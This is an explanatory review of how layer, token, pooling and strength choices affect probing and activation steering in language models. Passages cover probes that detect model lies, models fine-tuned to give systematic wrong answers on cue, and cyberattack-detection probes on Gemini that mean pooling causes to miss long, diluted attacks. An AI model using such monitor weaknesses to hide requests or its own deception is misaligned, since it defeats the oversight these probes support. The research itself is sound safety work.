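# Layer, token position and scaling choices in probing and activation steering experiments

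## How probes and steering vectors are built, and where the choices arise

Probing and activation steering both use a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property of the text from its activations, such as whether a statement is true. In activation steering, the researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, to make its output more or less sycophantic, for example. Both techniques take little compute and leave the model's parameters unchanged. The researcher must choose a layer and a token position for either technique, and steering also requires a scale and a strength. A vector that works well at one setting can have no effect at another, or ruin the output.

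### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text roughly as long as a short word. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back on:

x(next) = x + (what the layer computes from x)

This running vector, one per token, is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits, which are raw scores for every token that could come next. Because models differ in their number of layers, papers often give a layer's depth as a fraction of the total. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so layer 13 is at a depth of about 0.4.

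Inside each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens. In models of this type, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at each token can therefore reflect only that token and the ones before it, so within a question, only the last token's activation can reflect the whole question.

Each layer also normalizes its input before computing anything. It rescales its own copy of the activation vector to a standard size, so its computation depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length. The effect of a steering vector therefore depends heavily on how long it is relative to the activation. Adding a vector of length 5 can sharply turn an activation of length 5 but barely turns one of length 100. Activations tend to grow longer with depth, so the same steering vector tends to turn them less at later layers.

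### Building a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe for image classifiers. They fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer without changing the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images fell from 0.94 near the bottom of the network to 0.31 near the top. The error fell because the information about the image became easier for a linear classifier to use. The upper layers can't have held more of it, since a later layer has only what earlier layers pass on. A probe's score measures this ease of use, so a low score at some layer does not show that the model lacks the information there.

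The usual arrangement for language models is the same. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting vulnerabilities in code, describes placing one classifier after each layer and training it on labeled examples.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, give a typical recipe. They turned TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran every pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded activations at the last token. They then fitted linear classifiers (probes) on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Less typically, each probe used the output of a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, whereas most work on steering uses the whole residual stream.

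Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and that two positive texts gave (3,1) and (5,1) while two negative texts gave (1,1) and (1,3). The positive mean is (4,1) and the negative mean is (1,2), so their difference is (3,−1). A simple probe uses this difference as its weights, giving an activation (x,y) the score 3x − y. The positives then score 8 and 14, and the negatives 2 and 0. The point halfway between the two means scores 6, which is a natural threshold. Most papers instead use logistic regression, which fits the weights to best predict the labels and generally gives a somewhat different direction.

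Scores on the four training texts show little about how well the probe works, because it was trained on them. On four new texts, the positives at (4,2) and (2,3) score 10 and 3, and the negatives at (2,1) and (1,2) score 5 and 1. The positive scores higher in three of the four possible positive-negative pairs. That fraction, 0.75, is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no threshold, so a probe that ranks texts well gets a high AUROC even if its cutoff is badly placed.

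Real texts have many tokens, and a probe that uses more than one needs a pooling rule to combine their scores into one. For example, suppose a text has three tokens with activations (1,1), (1,2) and (4,3), which the probe scores as 2, 1 and 9. The average score is 4, which is below the threshold, but the maximum is 9, which is well above it. The pooling rule therefore changes how the probe classifies the text, and the probe's weights don't determine which rule is right.

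### Building a steering vector

The difference of means that served as a probe can also serve as a steering vector. In symbols,

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ are activations on positive and negative examples. To steer, the researcher replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the model carry on from there. The number α is the steering strength; many papers call it the multiplier or coefficient.

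In the toy example, v = (3,−1) has norm, or length, √10, about 3.16. The activation h = (2,2) scores 4 on the probe above, which puts it on the negative side. With α = 0.5, the researcher adds (1.5,−0.5) to h and gets (3.5,1.5), which scores 9, on the positive side. The added vector has length 1.58 and the original activation has length 2.83, so the relative strength is 1.58/2.83, or about 0.56.

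An α of 0.5 doesn't by itself tell a reader how large the push is. Some researchers first divide v by its norm, so that it has length 1. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions side by side. In the toy case, the shortened vector at α = 0.5 moves (2,2) only to about (2.47,1.84), a relative strength of 0.18. The direction and α are the same as before, but the push is less than a third as large. To compare strengths across papers, a reader needs the relative strength or enough information to work it out.

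A direction that works well for probing may not work well for steering. Li and colleagues tried several directions on LLaMA-7B and searched for the best strength for each. Their main score multiplies how truthful the answers are by how informative they are, so a model can't score well by declining every question. The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% when steering along a random direction, 34.8% along the probes' weights, and 42.3% along the difference of means.

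Almost any sufficiently large vector will change a model's output. To show that an effect depends on a particular direction, researchers must therefore show that a vector of the same length in another direction, such as a random one, has a weaker or different effect. This comparison is called a norm-matched control.

Researchers must also choose how to measure the effect of steering. On multiple-choice questions, they can compute the logit difference, the model's raw score for the target answer minus its raw score for the other one. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured it at seven steering strengths (α) from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and called the slope steerability. If the logit difference climbs steadily from −2 at α = −1 to 4 at α = 1, steerability is 3. Inputs with a negative slope, where steering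 pushes the model away from the target, are called anti-steerable. Slopes vary widely between inputs. Free text has no such simple score, so most researchers ask a second language model, the judge model, to rate each response for the target behavior or for coherence.

### The founding papers and their settings

Four papers from 2023 set the pattern for most later work, and no two of them used the same settings.

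Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Anger" and "Calm". They padded the shorter prompt, subtracted the activations token by token, and added the resulting sequence of vectors to the user's prompt, starting at its first token. Most of their examples use GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They chose the layer and coefficient by grid search, usually over layers 6 to 24 and coefficients 3 to 20. The chosen values varied widely: layer 6 and +15 for praise versus hurt, layer 20 and +10 for anger, and layer 23 and +1 for a conspiracy theory. Some of these vectors are much larger than the activations they are added to. They estimate that the anger vector at +10 is nearly ten times as long as the activation, so after normalization it makes up around 90% of the next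 layer's input.

Li and colleagues independently developed a method that edits attention heads. They picked the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate and shifted each head's activations along the chosen direction by 15 standard deviations, again for every token the model generated. Because a head's output feeds directly into the residual stream, this amounts to adding one constant vector at each affected layer.

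In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) grouped reading and steering under one name. To read a concept, they put each text in a template with a question about how much of the concept it contains, recorded the activations and fitted a linear model to them. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) distinguishes their two steering methods. One adds or subtracts a fixed reading vector, and the other runs a pair of contrasting prompts through the model and uses the difference in their activations. Deshpande and colleagues class the paper with those that steer the residual stream at the last few tokens.

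Later papers most often copy the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), which Tan and colleagues and others cite under the first author's earlier surname, Rimsky. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. The vector is the average difference between activations at that letter. Because everything before the letter is identical within a pair, most irrelevant content cancels. The letters themselves cancel only if the answer that shows the behavior is A about as often as B, so Tan and colleagues randomize the order of the options. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token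 after the user's prompt. They settled on layer 13 in the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat and usually found layer 14 or 15 best in the 13B version. They kept the multipliers small because larger ones degraded the writing, mostly using −1 and 1 and going up to 2 in examples of free text.

### Two layers and two sets of tokens

Steering thus involves a layer and a set of tokens to read the vector from, and a layer and a set of tokens to add it to. Papers often report a single layer without saying whether it was used for both. The tokens usually differ. In CAA, the researcher reads the vector from one answer letter at the end of a multiple-choice question, then adds it to every token of a free-form reply.

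Papers that use the same method name can make different choices. Tan and colleagues describe their procedure as CAA but add the vector at the last token only. Deshpande and colleagues also use CAA, reading the vector at the final token of the input, and in their main experiments they steer at all layers at once. Some differences are smaller than they sound. Deshpande and colleagues add the vector to the last token at every step of generation. If the software stores its earlier computations, as standard software does, each generated token gets the vector once, which is nearly the rule Panickssery and colleagues use. The same layer number can also refer to points one layer apart, because Turner and colleagues add their vector to the input of a layer, while Deshpande and colleagues add it to the output.

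A further difficulty is that the choices interact. Turner and colleagues read anger vectors at different layers and added each one at layer 20. The vector read at layer 20 made the completions angry. The difference between the two words' raw embeddings had at most a very small effect, and a vector read just before layer 2 had an intermediate effect. They conclude that the first two layers contribute substantially to building the anger direction. That may be right, but they also report that activations are much shorter in early layers and that their length jumps between layers 0 and 2. The vectors from early layers were probably shorter too, and the steering effect rose over the same layers as the length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the later vectors worked better because of their direction or their length.

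Panickssery and colleagues point out that adding a vector at every token limits how large it can be before the text gets worse, and they suggest that a larger vector might work if it is added at fewer tokens. The layer also affects how much the choice of tokens matters. A vector added to an early token at a low layer can affect later tokens through the many attention layers above it, while a vector added near the top has almost no layers left through which to do so.

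Deshpande and colleagues catalogue 14 settings in a steering experiment, and the table below regroups them with those of probing.

| Choice | Applies to | Settings in the papers above |
|---|---|---|
| Example texts | both | one prompt pair (Turner and colleagues); hundreds of pairs (Panickssery and colleagues); 128 randomly matched pairs (Deshpande and colleagues) |
| Site | both | residual stream (most papers); attention heads (Li and colleagues) |
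| Layer for reading | both | each layer in turn, or one layer chosen by a sweep |
| Tokens for reading, and pooling | both | last token of question and answer (Li and colleagues); answer letter (Panickssery and colleagues); every token of a short prompt, without pooling (Turner and colleagues) |
| Fitting method | both | difference of means; logistic regression |
| Normalization of the vector | steering | none; length 1; equal length across behaviors (Panickssery and colleagues); standard deviations of the activations (Li and colleagues) |
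| Layer for adding | steering | one layer; all layers (Deshpande and colleagues) |
| Tokens for adding | steering | from the first token of the prompt; last token; every token after the prompt |
| Strength α | steering | −1.5 to 1.5 (Tan and colleagues); 0.1 to 1.0 (Deshpande and colleagues); 15 standard deviations (Li and colleagues) |
| Measure of success | both | accuracy or AUROC for probes; logit difference or a judge model's rating for steering |
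| Examples used to choose the settings | both | a validation set, or the test questions themselves |

### Sweeps and validation sets

Early researchers had no theory to predict which layer or strength would work best, so they ran sweeps, repeating the same experiment with many values of a setting and keeping the best one. Testing every combination of settings is impractical. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways to choose one layer for reading activations and one for adding the vector. With three token rules for reading, three for adding, and ten strengths, a full sweep would take over 92,000 runs for a single behavior.

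Researchers fix most settings and sweep one or two. Panickssery and colleagues first searched for the best layer at a constant multiplier, then tried several multipliers at that layer. They acknowledge that this could skew the choice of layer. If layer 20 worked best but needed a multiplier of 3, for example, they would have missed it in a sweep at a multiplier of 1.

A sweep is also likely to overstate how well the best layer works, because some of the differences between 32 layers are due to chance. The usual remedy is to build the vector on a training set, choose the settings on a validation set, and report results on a separate test set. Tan and colleagues split each of their datasets this way, with 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. Li and colleagues chose the number of heads and the strength with 10% of the TruthfulQA questions, half for training and half for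 validation. Panickssery and colleagues instead scored their layer sweep on the same 50 held-out questions per behavior that they used to evaluate steering. This seems to have done little harm to their choice of layer, since Tan and colleagues swept all layers of the same 7B chat model on validation data, across many more behaviors, and also arrived at layer 13.

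## Probing experiments that vary the layer and the tokens read

Sweeping over layers and tokens takes much less compute for probes than for steering vectors, because a researcher can run the texts through the model once, save the activations at every layer and token, and train thousands of probes on them. Probes at most layers above the first third of a model work about equally well on new texts of the same kind as the training texts. The choice of layer and tokens matters more when the probe is applied to other kinds of text.

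### The layer on familiar texts

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested ten depths in three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B). They probed for three concepts: whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true, whether a Yelp review is positive, and whether the model can reach a correct answer to a trivia question. Every probe read the last token of the text.

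At one eighth of the way up, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.92 across models and concepts. At three eighths it ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, and from there upward it varied by at most 0.04 for any one model and concept. For truthfulness in Llama, for example, AUROC was 0.886 at layer 4, 0.958 at layer 12, 0.960 at layer 14 and still 0.937 at layer 28. Sadeghi and Becker had fixed a depth of about 0.44 in advance for their main experiments. Averaged over the three concepts, that layer came within 0.004 of the best one in every model. (Steering was far more sensitive to the layer than probing was.)

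When the curve is this flat, which layer scores highest means little, because a different sample of questions could easily have put another layer first. For the trivia questions in Llama, the best layer, 28, scored only 0.006 higher than layer 14, and the confidence intervals overlapped. They also overlapped for every other model and concept.

### The Earliest Informative Layer rule

If twenty layers score about the same, a researcher needs some other reason to choose between them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, proposed taking the lowest layer that is nearly as good as the best. They count a layer l as informative if

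AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

and choose the earliest informative layer. AUROC here is the score on validation examples of the same kind as the training examples, which researchers call in-distribution data. If no layer qualifies, which can only happen when every layer does worse than guessing, they use the middle layer.

Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness scores for Llama illustrate the rule. The best AUROC is 0.960, which is 0.46 above guessing. Ninety-five percent of 0.46 is 0.437, so a layer needs an AUROC of at least 0.937 to count as informative. Layer 8 falls just short at 0.931, and layer 10 passes at 0.946. Among the ten layers tested, the rule therefore selects layer 10, which is four layers below the best-scoring layer and has an AUROC 0.014 lower on familiar data.

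Mallen and colleagues wanted an early layer because of how probes from different layers performed on unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 question sets, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a character named Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned one named Bob. In the addition set, for example, the model learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Averaged over the models, probes from middle layers still tracked the correct answer. Those from later layers transferred less predictably, and those from the earliest layers found little signal of any kind.

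A probe trained at a given layer can do well in-distribution and fail on other data. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe can score well by reading either one, and validation on those prompts can't reveal which. In Bob's prompts, the two differ. Later layers are closer to the output, so a probe there is more likely to pick up the coming answer instead of the correct one.

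The later layers still contained the correct answer on Bob's prompts. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe directly on those prompts with the true labels, it reached an AUROC of about 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for a probe trained the same way on Alice's prompts. But a probe trained only on Alice's prompts could miss this information in Bob's.

In their hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. They scored the result as a share of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's wrong answers (average AUROC 0.53) and one trained on the truth (0.87). At the Earliest Informative Layer, logistic regression on the last token of the prompt recovered 68% of the gap. Another version, which appended each possible answer to the prompt and read the activations at the answer token, recovered 75%. The difference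 may not be due to token position alone, because the second probe gets two activations per question and the first gets one. Both figures may also slightly overstate how well the Earliest Informative Layer rule works, since it was based partly on transfer curves from the same models.

### When validation picks a layer that is too early

An early layer can also be the wrong choice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, to see whether the probes still recognize falsehoods when the model plays a character who believes them, such as a flat-earther. For each probe, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on validation examples held out from the probe's own training set. This gave a layer between 18 and 34 for most probes, but layers 4 and 5 for two probes taken from work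 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

Von Klinski and colleagues thought these layers implausible, so they chose again by performance on a separate set of role-play dialogues, which gave layers 22 and 36. The table shows the AUROC of both probes at both layers. In the "own prompt" test, each true answer follows an ordinary assistant prompt and each false one follows the character's prompt. In the "shared prompt" test, both follow the character's prompt. Each of the last three tests reverses a cue that usually goes along with truth, so that the false answer is the more likely one, the one that matches the character's private belief, or the one that obeys a formatting instruction.

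| Probe | Layer | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest versus dishonest instruction | 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| Honest versus dishonest instruction | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

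The early layers are close to guessing on most tests, and in every column the later layer's score is further from 0.5. It is not always higher, since the instruction probe scores lower at layer 22 than at layer 4 on three of the five tests. A score far below 0.5 still indicates signal. An AUROC of 0.170 means that the probe ranks the false answer above the true one 83% of the time, so it must be responding strongly to something. The probes therefore pick up little that bears on these tests in the early layers and much more in the later ones, but some of what they pick up there leads them to rank false answers above true ones.

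The training data may explain why layer 4 would do best on validation data for the instruction probe. Its examples are factual statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so the instruction alone is enough to tell the two classes apart. A few layers of attention could carry that difference forward to the tokens of the statement. The validation examples contain the same instructions, so the probe would reach its top score within a few layers, and a rule that prefers the earliest top-scoring layer would select it. This explanation fits the other probe less well. That probe is the difference between the activations on "Yes" and "No" as answers to a single question, and two different words should be separable at the first layer, not just from layer 5.

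Choosing the layer on data from a different source helped, but only partly. At layer 22, the instruction probe still did worse than guessing when both answers followed the character's prompt. The Earliest Informative Layer rule would not have helped. It accepts a layer with 95% of the best margin, while von Klinski and colleagues' rule requires the full margin, so on the same validation scores it can only pick the same layer or an earlier one.

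Another pair of probes in the same paper suggests that the training data matter more here than the layer. Von Klinski and colleagues trained one probe on plain true and false statements, following earlier work. For the second, they mainly added questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Both probes read layer 20, chosen by validation, at the token that ends the model's turn. On the compliance test, AUROC rose from 0.105 with the first probe to 1.000 with the second. This was expected because they designed the extra questions to break the link between truth and obedience. The shared-prompt test, where AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976, is more informative because they did not train on such characters.

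### Turning many token scores into one

Most of the probes described so far read a single token, but the two from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read many tokens of the model's response. For such probes, the pooling rule, which combines the token scores into one score, matters more as texts get longer. Suppose a linear probe gives the tokens of a text the scores s₁ to s_T, and a positive pooled score means the probe detects the concept. One text has six tokens with the scores −2, −1, 6, −1, −2 and −3, and a longer version has 94 more tokens that each score −1. The table shows whether the probe detects the concept in each version under five pooling rules.

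| Rule | Formula | 6 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | −3 | −1 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T) / T | −0.5 | −0.97 |
| Max | the largest sᵢ | 6 | 6 |
| Attention | Σ wᵢsᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ) | 2.85 | −0.55 |
| Max of rolling means (window of 2) | the largest mean of two neighboring scores | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In attention pooling, the probe learns a second set of weights, which gives each token an importance aᵢ. In the example, the third token has an importance of 2 and all the others have 0. In the short text, the third token gets about 60% of the total weight, and the probe classifies the text as positive. In the long text, the 99 other tokens together outweigh it, and the classification becomes negative. Attention pooling resists dilution better than the mean does, but it still fails when the text is long enough. The two rules that take a maximum give the same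 answer at either length.

"Max pooling" also refers to two different operations. Some researchers score every token and keep the highest score, as in the table. Others take the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens, then score the resulting vector. With activations (3,0) and (0,3) and a probe that computes x − y, the token scores are 3 and −3, so the first method gives 3. The second method builds the vector (3,3), which matches neither token, and gives 0. With mean pooling, the order makes no difference if the probe is linear.

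### Comparisons on ordinary passages

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for pooling a passage's activations into one vector. It tested them on 17 concepts, including academic tone, toxicity, hedging and planning, in three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long. For each rule, Agarwal trained a logistic regression on the pooled vectors from up to 700 positive and 700 negative passages and measured AUROC with five-fold cross-validation.

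A rule labelled "hierarchical" scored highest, averaging 0.780 over concepts and models. The plain mean scored 0.770, the last token 0.764, the maximum of each number 0.748 and the first token 0.502. The first token has to score poorly because it comes before everything it would need to reflect. A randomly chosen token scored 0.765, so the last token had no special advantage in these passages. The gap between the hierarchical rule and the last token was larger on the six concepts of medium difficulty, ranging from 0.042 to 0.113.

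There are two reasons to be careful with this ranking. First, the hierarchical rule is almost the same as the plain mean. It splits the passage into four equal parts, averages each part and then averages the four results. For a passage of 400 tokens, this gives the plain mean. With 401 tokens, the last part is three tokens shorter than the others, so its tokens get about 2% more weight than in the plain mean. A difference this small seems unlikely to raise the average AUROC by 0.01. Second, the "first token" and "CLS" rules have the same formula in Agarwal's definitions but score 0.50 and 0.66. The code must depart from the definitions somewhere, and it may do so for the winning rule as well.

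The statistical evidence is also weaker than the average ranks suggest. Agarwal reports that two rules must differ by 8.07 places in average rank for the difference to be significant. The average ranks are 4.7 for the hierarchical rule, 7.0 for the plain mean and 13.1 for the last token, so the last token does significantly worse than the hierarchical rule but not significantly worse than the plain mean.

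Agarwal also reports that the results hardly change with the layer, but the evidence mostly shows that the same concepts are hard at every layer. The benchmark covered three layers per model and used the one where mean pooling worked best, which was the last layer in Llama, about two thirds of the way up in Gemma and halfway up in Mistral. Scores at different layers of the same model had rank correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 across all 323 combinations of concept and rule. Average scores range from about 0.39 for the hardest concept to 0.96 for the easiest, while most rules differ by a few hundredths at most. The correlations would therefore be high even if the order of the leading rules changed completely from layer to layer.

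The hardest concepts, which are causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality, average between 0.39 and 0.41. Agarwal treats these scores as close to guessing and as a sign that the models do not represent the concepts well at the chosen layer. But guessing would give 0.5, so scores this far below it need an explanation. The cause may be that Agarwal made each negative passage for these concepts by removing the telltale words from a positive one. If the cross-validation put the two versions of a passage in different fifths of the data, the probe would often have trained on a near-copy with the opposite label, which would lower its score. Unless this possibility is ruled out, the low scores are weak evidence about how well the models represent these concepts.

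Sadeghi and Becker's comparison is smaller and easier to interpret. They tested three ways of using the tokens to detect truthfulness and sentiment in their three models. Reading only the last token gave an AUROC between 0.957 and 0.983. Taking the highest token score was worse in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10. Averaging the activations lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, although none of the gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because it is expressed throughout a review, while whether an answer is true may not be clear until its last word.

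The large loss from the maximum may partly reflect how Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probe. They fitted its direction on last tokens only and then applied it to every token in the text. Activations in the middle of a sentence have different averages and spread, so a direction fitted on last tokens may give some of them high scores for reasons unrelated to the concept. For mean pooling, in contrast, they refitted the direction on the averaged activations. Their result therefore shows that a last-token probe should not be run over every token, but they did not test a probe fitted on all tokens, which might do better under the maximum rule.

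### Long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects from the choice of pooling rule in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained nearly all the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to a short request. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

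All the probes read a single layer from the middle of the model. Kramár and colleagues trained each type from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on validation data. They also chose each probe's detection threshold on validation data, which contained no long prompts. The overall error in the last column is a weighted average over nine test sets that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

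| Probe and pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, max of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention in training, max in testing | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then max | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

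The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because the probe is trained the same way in both. In the second row, the probe's output is the highest value reached by a running average of the token scores, in which each new token has a weight of one half. This lowers the share of missed attacks from 99% to under 2% but raises the false alarm rate on long prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. The third and fourth rows show a more extreme version of the same tradeoff.

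The misses come from dilution, as in the toy example, because a request of a few dozen tokens has almost no influence on the average of a million scores. The false alarms occur because every extra token gives a maximum rule another chance to trigger one. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, and tokens were independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Averaging over a short window before taking the maximum helps because a single stray token is no longer enough to trigger an alarm, while a real request still fills the window.

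The window rule has ten attention heads, each with its own learned weights, and the linear probes have none, so not all of its advantage over them comes from pooling. It also isn't the best method in every test. It missed 26% of attacks that unfold over several turns, while the moving average missed only 5% but raised false alarms on 75% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention pooling did very well on public datasets where the test texts resembled the training texts.

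Only a handful of rules beat the mean in PoolBench, yet it missed almost every long attack in the test by Kramár and colleagues. These results are compatible because the texts and measures differ. Agarwal's passages are a few hundred tokens long, and a quality such as academic tone is present throughout, whereas the harmful part of a long attack can be less than a thousandth of the prompt. PoolBench used AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks texts, while Kramár and colleagues applied a fixed threshold chosen on short prompts. Mean pooling might miss fewer long attacks with a threshold set for long prompts, but it would also raise more false alarms. Before choosing a rule, a researcher needs to know how much of the text is likely to carry the concept and how long the longest texts will be.

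### Reading a concept and changing it

A high score in a layer sweep or a pooling comparison doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. In their main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker test a closely related question, whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that changes the model's behavior most.

They compared a whole range of directions, given by

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

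Here Δμ is the difference of means, the matrix Σ describes how much the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula turns the direction away from the parts of the activation that vary a lot within a class, because they make a classifier less reliable. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and the result is the plain difference of means.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the positive and negative means differ by 2 in both, and the variance within each class is 1 for the first number and 9 for the second. With λ = 0, the direction gives the first number nine times the weight of the second. With λ = 5, the average of the two variances, the ratio falls to 2.3 to 1, and with λ = 500 it is almost 1 to 1. The second number is of little use for telling the classes apart because it is so noisy. But the class means differ as much in it as in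 the first, so a push toward the positive examples has to change both.

Sadeghi and Becker used each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector. They measured how much each vector changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, and compared the directions at strengths that gave the same small change, so that no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

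For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe differed from the best steering vector in all three models. Probing worked best when λ was near the average variance within the classes, with AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested. For truthfulness, steering with λ at the average variance shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means.

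The size of the gap depended on which text the probe read. For sentiment, the direction at the average variance steered 76% to 100% as strongly as the difference of means when the probe read up to 120 words of each review, although the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a short closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on the steering prompt itself, the figure dropped to between 22% and 54%. For truthfulness, the match between probing and steering was still incomplete, because they read the directions at the last token of the answer but began steering at the last token of the prompt. The study covers three models of moderate size and one way of constructing directions, but it gives good reason to test a probe's direction before steering with it.

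PoolBench offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Agarwal also built steering vectors from the pooled activations, and the pooling rule that ranked second for reading had almost no steering effect in Llama and Gemma. But nearly all the steering effects in the benchmark were small, and the differences between rules were barely larger than the noise from generating the text.

The "quirky" models are the clearest example of a model holding information it does not act on. In Bob's prompts, a probe at the final layer could recover the correct answer almost as well as in Alice's, even though the model gave the wrong one. The two cases would have looked nearly identical in a sweep that measured only AUROC. To find out whether a model relies on what a probe reads, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Even a successful edit shows only that the direction can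 influence the output, not that the model depends on it when nobody intervenes.

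## Steering experiments that vary the layer

A steering vector usually has little effect in a model's first and last layers and works best somewhere in between. The best layer differs between models and behaviors, and it is often several layers away from the one where a probe scores highest. Layer sweeps take much more compute for steering than for probing, so some researchers try to choose the layer from the activations alone.

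### What a layer sweep finds

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) swept all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that takes text, audio and images. At each layer, they took the difference between the mean activations for emotional and neutral examples and removed its components along the two directions in which the activations vary most. They scaled the resulting vector to 8% or 12% of the length of the activation it changes, so the relative strength was the same at every layer. The model then replied five times to each of 20 neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated how likely each reply was to express the target emotion. With three emotions and two strengths, the sweep produced 16,800 replies.

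Steering had almost no effect in layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. At the higher strength, the effect on joy peaked at layer 18, where steering raised the classifier's probability by 0.19. The effect on anger peaked at layer 17 (0.08) and on sadness at layer 20 (0.04). The combined effect peaked at layer 18 at the lower strength and layer 20 at the higher one, so the best layer shifts a little with strength even within one model.

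The best layer can shift much more between models. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the best layer for steering refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. Even at layer 20 of the Qwen model, steering moved 71% of inputs away from the target. *Where to Steer* (2026) is mainly about choosing a layer for each input. For its fixed-layer baseline, it runs a new sweep for every behavior and keeps the layer with the highest average steerability.

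### Why middle layers often work best

The usual explanation has two parts. First, the model must already represent the concept at the layer where the researcher extracts the vector. In early layers, a difference of means may mostly capture which words the examples contain. Second, enough layers must remain after the vector is added for it to change what they compute. A vector added after the last layer can do little more than make certain words more likely at every step.

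*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the two parts because its vectors don't come from activations. The researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust a vector until the model solved more math problems, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. They trained one vector at a time, at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

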